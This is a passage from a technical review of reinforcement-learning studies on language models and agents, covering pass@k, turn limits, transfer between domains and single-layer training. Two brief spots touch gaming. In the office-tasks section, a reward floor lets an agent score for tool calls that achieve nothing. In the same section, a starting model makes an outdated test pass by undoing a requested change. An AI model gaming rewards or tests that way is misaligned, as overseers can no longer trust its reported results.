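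The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would count a better chain of known steps as an improvement of an old strategy, while Abdulsalam and colleagues count a merged step as a new strategy. The tasks also required different amounts of change. A merged step combines two moves that the model already makes in succession, whereas backward reasoning is more than a small change to forward reasoning. The forward-only model never found backward reasoning, although it would have helped. Training length may also matter, since the runs in *Select and Improve* lasted 500 to 1,000 training steps and merged steps took thousands of iterations to become common.

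Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests measuring before training whether the model can perform each step of a solution separately and whether it ever samples a complete solution. If it can do both, reinforcement learning should mostly sharpen what it already does. If it knows the steps but almost never completes a solution, training may teach it to combine them, but only if it samples some complete solutions that can be rewarded. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some that had mastered every step still failed to improve because no rollout ever succeeded, which is the same problem as in an all-failure group. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. These results suggest that what training can add depends heavily on what the starting model occasionally does.

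### Limiting attempts and turns

Agentic tasks might leave more room for new abilities, as Yue and colleagues suggested, because an agent can act on what it finds out. To give the nationality of a film's director, it must first look up the director's name and then search for that person's nationality. Making more attempts with only one search each cannot replace the second search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines pass@(k,T), which applies the usual pass@k estimate to k attempts of at most T turns each.

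Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 200 search questions and tested it on 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, with 64 attempts per question and up to five turns per attempt. The trained model solved 81 questions and the starting model 77. They call this a genuine expansion, but the trained model gained only five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence is stronger in their comparison with SFT on the same 200 questions, where the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine test questions that the SFT model missed and missed one that the SFT model solved.

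In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues provide much broader evidence from training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on four tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling through the ice. DeepCoder-MT turns DeepCoder's contest problems into a dialogue in which the agent submits a program, sees the test results and revises the program. BFCL requires the agent to call software tools, and InterCode-SQL requires it to query databases.

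On all four tasks, the trained models stayed ahead of their starting models as k rose to 128. The result also held when PPO or GiGPO replaced GRPO, with two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench. Yue and colleagues found the reverse in single-turn tasks.

The lead depended on having enough turns, however. The table gives the success rates of the 4-billion-weight model within eight attempts, before and after GRPO training:

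| Task | Full turn limit | With a quarter of the turns, before → after (%) | With all the turns, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 | 30.3 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 34.0 → 29.2 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
| BFCL | 24 | 3.0 → 2.5 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 23.1 → 23.1 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, the trained model was no better on any task. Some lakes are too wide for either model to cross in so few turns. But an agent can in principle submit a correct program or query in its first turn, and the trained model had no advantage on those two tasks either.

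### Better recovery, not better single actions

Zhu and colleagues then compared single actions by putting both versions of the 4-billion-weight model in the same situations, half taken from each version's rollouts, and sampling 16 actions from each version. They scored FrozenLake actions by their exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards, and DeepCoder-MT actions by the share of tests that the submitted program passed. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT.

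The result reversed when Zhu and colleagues introduced a mistake, either by forcing a step away from the goal on FrozenLake or by having a small model damage the program on DeepCoder-MT. The trained model chose the better action in 65.7% and 67.3% of these cases, respectively. It also finished more of the tasks than it did before training, 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT. On BFCL, it corrected a failed tool call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% before training. Its actions also compared better with those of the model before training later in a rollout than at the start.

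Both measures of quality have weaknesses. One assumes perfect play, but an agent that makes mistakes may be right to take a longer, safer route. The other, the share of tests passed, is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct, as the competition programming results showed, and an agent with turns to spare might reasonably submit a rough draft to see what fails. These weaknesses could explain why the trained model's ordinary actions look no better, but not why it succeeds more often after identical mistakes.

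### Twenty actions in a row

Small differences in the accuracy of single actions can produce large differences in the success rate of whole rollouts. Suppose a task needs 20 particular actions and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.8. It completes the task with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If training raises the probability for each action to 0.95, the probability of completing the task rises to about 36%.

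With eight attempts, the starting agent succeeds about 9% of the time and the trained agent 97%. With 128 attempts, the most that Zhu and colleagues allowed, the starting agent reaches only 77%, still clearly behind the trained agent. It would need about 400 attempts to reach 99%, or around 35,000 if the task took 40 actions. The two agents have the same abilities and differ only in how reliably they use them.

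A trained model may therefore beat the starting model at the largest k tested only because the task is long, not because it can do something new. Pass@k tests can't fully settle which is true because, as Qu points out, finite sampling can't distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a very small probability. The distinction hardly matters to someone using the agent, since a solution that needs 35,000 attempts is impractical. It matters more to a developer, who needs to know whether the starting model can already carry out the necessary steps.

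The example also shows why recovery needs spare turns. Suppose instead that each wrong action wastes a turn. An agent that is right 80% of the time finishes within 20 turns only 1% of the time, but with a limit of 30 turns it succeeds about 97% of the time. An agent that can't undo its mistakes stays near 1% whatever the limit. Training that taught only recovery would therefore seem to help greatly under a loose limit but not under a tight one, much like the pattern that Zhu and colleagues found.

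Zhu and colleagues looked for the same compounding in the models' probabilities on Terminal-Bench. They measured the negative log-likelihood of each action, which is higher for less probable text, under the starting model. It averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the starting model's own. The two sets of values overlapped a good deal, so most of the trained model's actions were ones the starting model might well have taken. For whole rollouts, they took the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the starting model's. This was about 228 for the trained model's successes and 26 for the starting model's. Among rollouts of similar length, the gap was still about 186.

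The 228 is weaker evidence than it looks. Text sampled from a policy is, on average, more probable under that policy than under another, and the difference adds up over a long rollout whether or not the policy has improved. The 228 also applies to only one exact wording, and the starting model might succeed with a different one. The 26 is perhaps more informative. It is positive, so training must also have made the starting model's own successes more probable, as sharpening would.

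### Training with varied turn limits

Zhu and colleagues propose BudgetMix, a simple remedy for the dependence on spare turns. It picks a random turn limit for each task, from 10% to 100% of the full limit in steps of 10%. All rollouts in the group get the same limit, and the prompt gives the total and the number of turns left. A rollout that runs out of turns earns zero reward. Short limits leave little room for retries, so the reward favours getting early actions right, while long limits still let the model earn reward after recovering from mistakes.

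Averaged over both model sizes, four tasks and three algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. It was still about 1 point ahead with all the turns, so the gains under tight limits did not make results at the full limit worse. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-weight model trained with GRPO had a success rate of 38.1% on DeepCoder-MT using BudgetMix, compared with 29.2% after ordinary training and 34.0% for the starting model. The quality of single actions stayed level or improved slightly during BudgetMix training but fell during ordinary training.

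More precise credit assignment helped less consistently. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, improved results under tight turn limits on FrozenLake, where states recur, but not on the programming or database tasks. BudgetMix doesn't need recurring states or a scorer for each step, but the developer must know roughly which turn limits the agent will face.

### A web agent that stopped improving

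Training sometimes fails to improve an agent, as Gan, Cai and colleagues reported in July 2026 in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, which reads both text and images, to operate simple web pages in the MiniWoB benchmark. They then ran GRPO 18 times, varying the learning rate (the size of each update), the KL penalty, the clipping and other settings.

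Gan and colleagues scored each run on 55 attempts at 11 tasks, using greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 49.1% of attempts and the best of the 18 runs in 52.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. They describe these as tasks the agent had largely mastered, which is a generous description of a 49.1% success rate, although the average combines tasks it nearly always solved with harder ones. Larger updates reduced success to 33.3% at one learning rate and to zero at twice that rate.

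The same software did work on other tasks. Gan and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on all 119 tasks in the benchmark and chose ten on which random sampling succeeded more often than greedy decoding. In one, drawing a line, greedy decoding never succeeded and sampling succeeded more than half the time. GRPO raised greedy success on these ten tasks from 20% to 42%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 8 to 40 points, and five of the six runs improved by at least 12 points.

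This gain looks like a very clear case of sharpening, since training turned a frequent behavior into the default one. On the 11 original tasks, sampling succeeded only 32% to 38% of the time, well below greedy decoding, so there was no better behavior for training to reinforce. Gan and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between sampled and greedy success rates before starting reinforcement learning. This is a sensible first check that takes little compute, but a greedy score can miss part of the benefit, because training could have made sampled attempts on the original tasks more reliable without changing the greedy result.

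In *MAG* (2026), GRPO raised another web agent's success rate within six attempts from 14.4% to 21.3%. Six attempts are far too few to find where the curves before and after training might cross, and the training groups included expert demonstrations, so the agent wasn't learning only from its own attempts.

Gan and colleagues also examined which weights caused the damage at high learning rates. They restored one group of weights at a time to its values before GRPO, a method called grafting, and tested the model again. On the harder tasks, the model damaged by the middle learning rate succeeded 11% of the time. Restoring only the attention weights raised this to 37%, about the level before GRPO, and restoring only the MLP weights raised it to 40%. Restoring the embedding, the matrix that converts tokens into vectors, raised it only to about 14%, even though those weights had changed the most.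 As a control, they restored random sets of weights of matching size, which gave 19% on average.

At the highest learning rate, the model recovered only when every group of weights was restored. The grafting experiments used only a few checkpoints of one small model. They also locate damage, which may not be in the same weights as a useful skill. But they show that the weights that change most in training can have the least effect on behaviour.

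## Tests of transfer between mathematics, code and agentic tasks

Most of the evidence so far compares a trained model with its starting model on the kind of task used in training. To test transfer, researchers train a model in one domain, test it in another, and subtract the starting model's score in that second domain. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, distinguish this from testing on new tasks of a familiar kind, such as shopping on eBay after training on Amazon. Much of the evidence that reinforcement learning "generalizes" comes from the easier test on familiar kinds of task.

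Training in one environment can improve a model much more on harder tasks there than on tasks in other environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only the easier WebShop tasks, and its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. When they trained on all the WebShop tasks, scores in four other environments rose by less than 5 points on average.

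### Gains and losses that are not transfer

A model may be able to solve a problem but give its answer in a form the checker can't read. Training in any domain will then raise the score if it teaches the model to write answers the checker can read. In an extreme case reported in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B-Base scored 9.8% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, because many of its programs contained the characters `\n` instead of actual line breaks. Replacing these characters with line breaks raised the score to 43.1% without any training.

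A cap on answer length can make useful training look harmful. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) capped answers at about 16,000 tokens. Under that cap, DeepCoder-14B, which was trained on code, scored 35.7% on LiveCodeBench, while its starting model scored 40.0%. In Agentica's own earlier tests, DeepCoder also scored below its starting model at that length, but clearly above it when answers could be longer.

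Transfer also depends on the starting model's earlier exposure to the test domain. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whichever of four domains it trained on, while its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it trained on those domains. Random rewards can also raise a Qwen model's MATH-500 score, so a gain on that test may show only that almost any training brings out mathematics the model already knew.

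### Eighteen released models and three controlled runs

Hu and colleagues first compared 18 open-weight models, trained by other developers, with their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covered medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other domains.

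A few models and benchmarks strongly affect these averages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on code fell by 23.3 points outside code, but almost all of that came from LegalBench, where it dropped from 61.7% to 17.5%. It improved on all four mathematics benchmarks. Its gain in code is just as suspicious, since its rise from 0.5% to 76.8% on MBPP looks like the result of fixing its answer format. Without this model and two others from the same project, the average gain within the trained domains is only 0.2 points.

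The controlled part of the study is more informative. Hu and colleagues ran GRPO three times on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Each run used 40,000 problems from a single domain and the same settings. The table gives some of the scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
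|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics improved six of the seven code benchmarks, while training on code had mixed effects on both mathematics and code. Scores in law hardly changed, and all three runs lowered scores in finance. The knowledge run's reward on its training questions rose by 71%, but its scores on the knowledge benchmarks fell overall. Its mathematics scores rose slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills that structured reasoning needs, but this starting model may have had room to improve in mathematics with almost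 any training.

Their broader explanation is that gains carry over between domains that need similar kinds of steps. They labelled the steps in another model's solutions to 1,470 tasks as planning, calculating, checking and so on, then compared the mix of steps in each domain. If p and q are the shares of a step type in two domains, the Jeffreys divergence is

$$J=\sum (p-q)\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

which is 0 for identical mixes. It came to 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. The order roughly fits the results, though three pairs of domains can't establish a rule.

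The pattern changed when the mathematics run was repeated on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model's score on MedQA, a set of medical questions, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the average gains inside and outside mathematics was about 5 points for both models, but these averages hide the reversal. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model medicine, so it had probably begun to answer in a format the test could score.

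### Separating prompts from rewards

Training on mathematics usually differs from training on chat in both the prompts and the kind of reward. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO with nearly identical settings, each time on 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was trained on human preferences and never given a correct answer.

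| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024–2026 (%) | HumanEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
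| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The last two columns measure how often a judge model prefers the answer to one from a version of GPT-4 on open-ended requests.

Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, yet the chat run scored within three problems of the mathematics run on MATH-500. It trailed by 2.6 points on AIME, but two runs of another configuration that differed only in their random seed were 1.5 points apart. Open-ended answers, however, improved most when training used both a reward model and open-ended prompts, and were far worse with answer checks, whichever prompts were used. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but still scored the chat run well above both answer-check runs.

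Results on Qwen3-8B-Base were similar. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gains in mathematics were much smaller. Its MATH-500 score rose from 43.6% to 46.8% with mathematics prompts and answer checks, and to 47.2% with chat prompts and the reward model.

Yin and colleagues argue that the models learned to reason better. On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0% after the chat run, while format errors fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%. But they counted endless repetition and mere restatements of the problem as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. They did no such analysis for code, where format probably matters more, since programming skill can hardly have changed as much as the HumanEval score did. That score fell to 7.3% after the first of 15 passes through the mathematics prompts and later recovered to 82.9%. They also didn't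 include a run with random rewards, which would have helped to show how much of the gain training would produce regardless of the reward.

These results conflict less with those of Hu and colleagues than they seem to. Yin and colleagues mainly used models that had only been pretrained, so their gains include learning how to answer at all. Hu and colleagues' small Qwen model had already been trained on R1's solutions, so it had less room for general improvement. Training on mathematics raised its mathematics scores by about 3 points, compared with 8 points on MATH-500 for Yin and colleagues. Both studies found that mathematics training also raised code scores in Qwen models. Neither tested agents, and Yin and colleagues trained only on single-turn answers of up to 3,072 tokens.

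### Transfer between agentic environments

Xi and colleagues trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used search questions (SearchQA), a text game about crafting items (TextCraft) and a simulated grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the change in score, in points, for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
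|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. Results for individual pairs of environments are not very reliable, since training on BabyAI lowered this model's WebShop score by 18.3 points but raised that of a 3-billion-parameter model by 13.1.

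Transfer can fail even between similar tasks. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. The model's success rate on telecom tasks from the same benchmark fell from 20.2% to 13.5%.

Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights in four environments to find out which properties of a training environment help agents in other environments. Agents did better in the other environments when the training environment gave them more information to read at each step, and when it made long sequences of actions harder to plan. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared agents for simulated laboratory work better than training on the household tasks in ALFWorld, even though household tasks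 look much more like laboratory work.

Four environments are too few for a convincing correlation, so Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training without changing the task, and its performance in other environments consistently improved. The experiment is much better evidence for the effect of information than of planning, which they did not vary in the same way. Having the agent reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in other environments. Fine-tuning beforehand preserved performance in the domains it covered but reduced it in others.

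### Office tasks that improved software work

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, report much broader transfer. In this Surge AI study, published in August 2026, they trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion weights and uses about 10 billion for each token. The 363 training tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, file systems and web browsers, but no software engineering. The trained model nevertheless improved on two software benchmarks:

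| Benchmark | What it tests | Before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 → 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 → 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software tools | 55.7 → 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repository repairs | 20.5 → 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 44.9 → 47.7 |

Toolathlon shows the largest gain, but it is the weakest evidence of transfer because the training tasks reused some of its tools. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is more persuasive. That benchmark has 731 tasks, and if the two sets of results were independent samples, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is too small to mean much by itself.

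Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to "task pressures", the ways an environment forces an agent to work carefully. A task may force it to form the right goal, keep track of what it has found, keep to a requirement while fixing something else, or check that the work is complete. In one scheduling task, the starting model identified the restriction to 2000-level courses, then picked a 1000-level course while fixing a problem with the credit limit. In a software task, it made an outdated test pass by restoring the behaviour it had been told to change. Both tasks penalise an agent for dropping the main requirement during a small repair, though their subjects are unrelated.

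On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5% before training, and reread the same information less often. But Mehta and colleagues drew up their list of pressures after reading attempts that only the trained model had completed, and they didn't run an experiment comparing training with and without a given pressure. Liu and colleagues' added details come closer to such an experiment.

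It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. The model first copied 3,000 successful rollouts from Kimi K2.6, a different model that could have passed on its own working habits. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward was the fraction of criteria met, r_g, but with a minimum for rollouts that met fewer than half:

$$r=\max(r_g,\,e),\qquad e=0.05\min(n,6)+0.05\,[\text{normal finish}]+0.05\,[\text{several different tools}]$$

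where n is the number of tool calls and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds. An agent could earn 0.40 by making six calls with varied tools and finishing normally, even if it achieved nothing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from trying harder and stopping properly, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge.

Xi and colleagues' small gains may be consistent with these results. Each of their environments has a narrow set of commands, and a policy can score well by learning those commands and the environment's layout. Office and software tasks both involve files, searches and long lists of requirements, so the same working habits are useful in both. The models also differ greatly in size, and Xi and colleagues did not add rollouts from a stronger model. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

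### From mathematics to agents and back

Yuan and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer from mathematics to agents. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics alone for 100 updates, then tested it on ALFWorld and WebShop. Success on ALFWorld rose from 1.3% to 11.6%. On WebShop, the partial-credit score rose from 8.3 to 21.8, but the rate of fully correct purchases stayed below 1%. A model that starts near zero can gain a lot by learning to issue valid commands, so these gains are weak evidence that mathematical skill helps an agent plan. Xi and colleagues trained agents on ALFWorld itself and reached success rates above 90%.

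Two other studies used tools in mathematics training, which makes it closer to agentic work. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports gains of up to 14.5% on science and code benchmarks after training on mathematics alone, but its method included both SFT and reinforcement learning. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on proof tasks based on textbooks. On CL-bench, a test outside mathematics, scores rose by 4.5 points for reasoning with specialist knowledge and 1.2 points for applying systems of rules, but the benefits did not clearly extend to carrying out procedures reliably.

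There is even less evidence of transfer from agentic tasks to mathematics. Yuan and colleagues added three games, Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper, to their mathematics training. In one version, a solver scored every move: +1 for a move it would choose, 0 for another legal move and −1 for an illegal one. AIME 2024 accuracy was 19.1% with mathematics alone, 22.5% with these step rewards and 17.7% when the games gave only a final reward. MATH-500 accuracy rose by about 2 points with either kind of game reward. But the runs with games also included more rollouts, and the reported error ranges come from retesting the same trained models, not from repeating the training. Every run included mathematics, so the experiment didn't test the effect of games alone. Xi and colleagues tested their agents only in other agentic environments, as did Liu and colleagues. Mehta and colleagues used five outside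 benchmarks, but none tests mathematics.

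## Training one layer at a time

Transfer tests show which tasks a trained model gets better at, but not which part of the network the improvement depends on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Is One Layer Enough?* by training one layer at a time. For each layer, they went back to the starting model, froze every weight outside that layer, ran reinforcement learning as usual and tested the result. A model with 28 layers therefore needs 28 runs, plus an ordinary run that trains every layer.

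The study covered seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, three algorithms (GRPO, Dr. GRPO and GiGPO), and tasks in mathematics, code and agentic decision-making. Training a single layer recovered most of the gain from full training, and in some cases exceeded it. The best layers were in the middle of the model, while those near the input and output contributed much less. Layer rankings were strongly correlated across tasks, datasets, algorithms and the two model families.

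That correlation is different from transfer, because the same layer can be the best one to train for both mathematics and code even if learning one doesn't improve performance on the other.

### Layer contribution

Zhang and colleagues define a layer's contribution as the fraction of the full training gain that the model recovers when only that layer is trained:

$$c_\ell=\frac{S_\ell-S_0}{S_{\text{full}}-S_0}$$

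S₀ is the score of the starting model, S_full the score after full training, and S_ℓ the score after training only layer ℓ. If these are 40, 60 and 58, the contribution is 18/20, or 0.9. The contribution is negative if training the layer makes the model worse, and above 1 if it improves the model more than full training does.

Contributions can't be added across layers. If two layers each reach 0.9, training both is unlikely to give 1.8 times the full gain, because training either one alone probably produces much the same improvement in a different place.

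The ratio is also unreliable when full training improves the score only a little. A score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. If the three scores have independent errors of that size, the ratio of 0.9 in the example has a standard error of about 0.13. If full training had gained 4 points instead of 20, the standard error would be about 0.67.

Picking the best layer after seeing the results biases its measured contribution upward. If all 28 layers truly contributed 0.8, and each measurement had an error of 0.1, the highest of the 28 measurements would be about 1.0 on average. This bias could explain some cases of one layer beating full training. A poor learning rate in the full run could also explain them, since large updates can damage a model, as they did in Gan and colleagues' web agent. But noise can't explain the correlated rankings, because random errors would put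 different layers on top each time.

The formula also counts every kind of gain equally, which is a harder problem. Suppose 15 of the 20 points in the example come from learning to put the answer where the checker can find it, and only 5 from better mathematics. A layer that learned only the answer format would still have a contribution of 0.75. The layer that scored 58 would still have a contribution of 0.9, although it gained only 3 of the 5 points from better mathematics.

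This matters particularly for Qwen models, because a better prompt alone can raise their mathematics scores a great deal. Training a single layer might therefore recover a large gain mainly by teaching the model how to respond. Similarly, under a tight limit on answer length, a model can improve its score by finishing sooner. Testing each model that had only one layer trained with a good prompt and a generous length limit would show how much of the recovered gain remains.

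### How one layer affects the rest

Even a single layer of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model has more than 200 million weights, far more than many of the LoRA adapters that developers train successfully. Training it also changes the input to every later layer, which can change what those layers do even though their weights are frozen.

For example, suppose a frozen attention layer gives two earlier tokens scores of 2 and 1. The layer exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the tokens get 73% and 27% of the attention. If training changes an earlier layer, the frozen matrices may produce scores of 1 and 2 from the altered vectors. The percentages then swap, and the frozen layer collects information mostly from the other token.

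The training software still has to backpropagate the gradient from the output through the frozen layers above the trained one. It can stop at the trained layer, because nothing below needs updating, and it has to store gradients and optimiser data for only that layer. This saves memory and some computing time, but a given number of steps still requires the same number of rollouts, and generating those usually takes most of the time in language model runs.

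### Robot policies with one trained layer

*Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of experiment on models that control robot arms. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper's main model, π₀.₅, has two stacks of 18 layers each. One processes the images and the instruction, and the other, a narrower stack called the action expert, produces the movements.

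Each of the 36 layers was trained separately on five simulated tasks, three times each. The starting model succeeded at these tasks 40% to 60% of the time. Training any one of the 14th to 17th of the action expert's 18 layers came close to the results of full training. Training only the 15th, the layer studied most closely, gave better results than full training on three of the five tasks.

The choice of layer mattered much more in the stack that processes images and language than in the action expert. On one task, training a single layer gave final success rates from 48.7% to 92.9% in the image and language stack, depending on the layer, and from 88.0% to 95.3% in the action expert.

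Unlike GRPO, this method trains the VLA to reproduce movements from a store of earlier attempts. Two smaller networks guide those attempts. One adjusts the proposed movements, and the other, a critic, picks the most promising. Both networks were trained in full throughout and might have been responsible for the improvement, so Jia and colleagues also tested the VLA without them. On its own, the VLA improved on all five tasks and by the end came close to the complete system on three.

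On one task, training a single layer of the action expert made later frozen layers give more attention to the tokens that represent movements and less to the instruction. Full training produced a similar shift. These measurements do not show that the shift in attention caused the higher success rates.

Training only part of a layer was also enough. Jia and colleagues trained one part of the 15th layer at a time: the attention weights, the MLP, or the part that normalises the layer's inputs. All three versions reached over 99% on one task and were within 3.6 points of training the whole layer on another. If training any of these parts works, success with one of them is weak evidence that the skill is located there.

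The method also worked on a real robot arm. After supervised training on demonstrations, the model put away scissors in 14 of 30 trials, inserted a screw in 21 and cut open a box in 13. After reinforcement learning on one layer, it succeeded in all 30 trials of each task. That layer held 0.98% of the weights that full training would have changed.

Full training also succeeded in every trial, so these tests can't show whether it was slightly better. A policy that fails 5% of the time would succeed in all 30 trials about one time in five. During training, a person could take over and correct the robot, and the model learned from those corrections.

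The robot experiments support the claim that training one layer can be enough, but the best layers were late in the stack rather than in the middle. Depth may mean something different here, because the action expert can draw on the other stack at every layer and doesn't have to process the images and instruction from the beginning.

### Enough, necessary or most changed

Training one layer may be enough to produce an improvement even if training that layer isn't necessary. If either of two layers can learn the improvement, the other can still learn it when one is frozen. Conversely, an improvement may require matching changes in two layers, in which case both must be trained.

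How much a layer changes in an ordinary run is a separate matter. Full training spreads its changes over all the layers, including those that would contribute little if trained alone, and a large change may have hardly any effect. Each of these questions requires a different experiment:

| Experiment | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Train only this layer | Whether changing it is enough for the gain |
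| Train everything except this layer | Whether the gain requires changing it |
| Compare the layer before and after full training | How much it changes |
| Remove the layer from a finished model | Whether the model relies on it to answer |

Unlike a removed layer, a frozen layer keeps working as it did before reinforcement learning. A model may therefore depend completely on a layer that never needs to change during reinforcement learning.

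Xiaomi froze the router of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a very large model, during training. The model still improved normally, even though it needs the router to run.

### Freezing and swapping layers in vision-language models

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested which layers must be trained for reinforcement learning to improve models that answer questions about images. They divided the layers into early, middle and late thirds, and ran reinforcement learning with one third frozen at a time.

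The table shows two of their measures. One is agreement, which requires the model to answer a mathematics question correctly both from the picture and from a written description, with a black image replacing the picture. The other is accuracy on mathematics questions that have no picture.

| Model | Agreement (%) | Text-only mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21 | 26 |
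| Trained with nothing frozen | 29 | 34 |
| Early third frozen | 31 | 36 |
| Middle third frozen | 29 | 38 |
| Late third frozen | 27 | 34 |

Li and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the gains depend on changing the middle and late layers and that freezing the late third eliminates them. With the late third frozen, the model kept 6 of the 8 points gained in agreement and all 8 in text-only mathematics. Freezing the middle third reduced neither gain, but it lowered a third measure, the share of questions that the model can answer only with the picture, from 33% to 25%.

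The freezing experiment is no more informative on public benchmarks, because full training produced little gain there to analyze. It raised the score on MathVista from 46.5% to 48.1% and on MathVerse from 37.0% to 37.8%, but lowered the score on MathVision from 18.4% to 14.1%.

They also made hybrids of three models that other developers had trained, copying thirds of each model trained by reinforcement learning into the version from before that stage. Copying the middle and late thirds raised agreement and text-only mathematics scores by 1 to 5 points in all three.

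Copying the early and middle thirds also raised five of the same six scores by 2 to 8 points and left the other unchanged, so the effect was not specific to the middle and late layers. In one model, copying only the early third raised text-only mathematics from 60% to 79%, although the fully trained model scored 62%. Neither training stage produced the hybrid's combination of layers, and a hybrid's score can evidently change for reasons that have little to do with where the model learned the skill.

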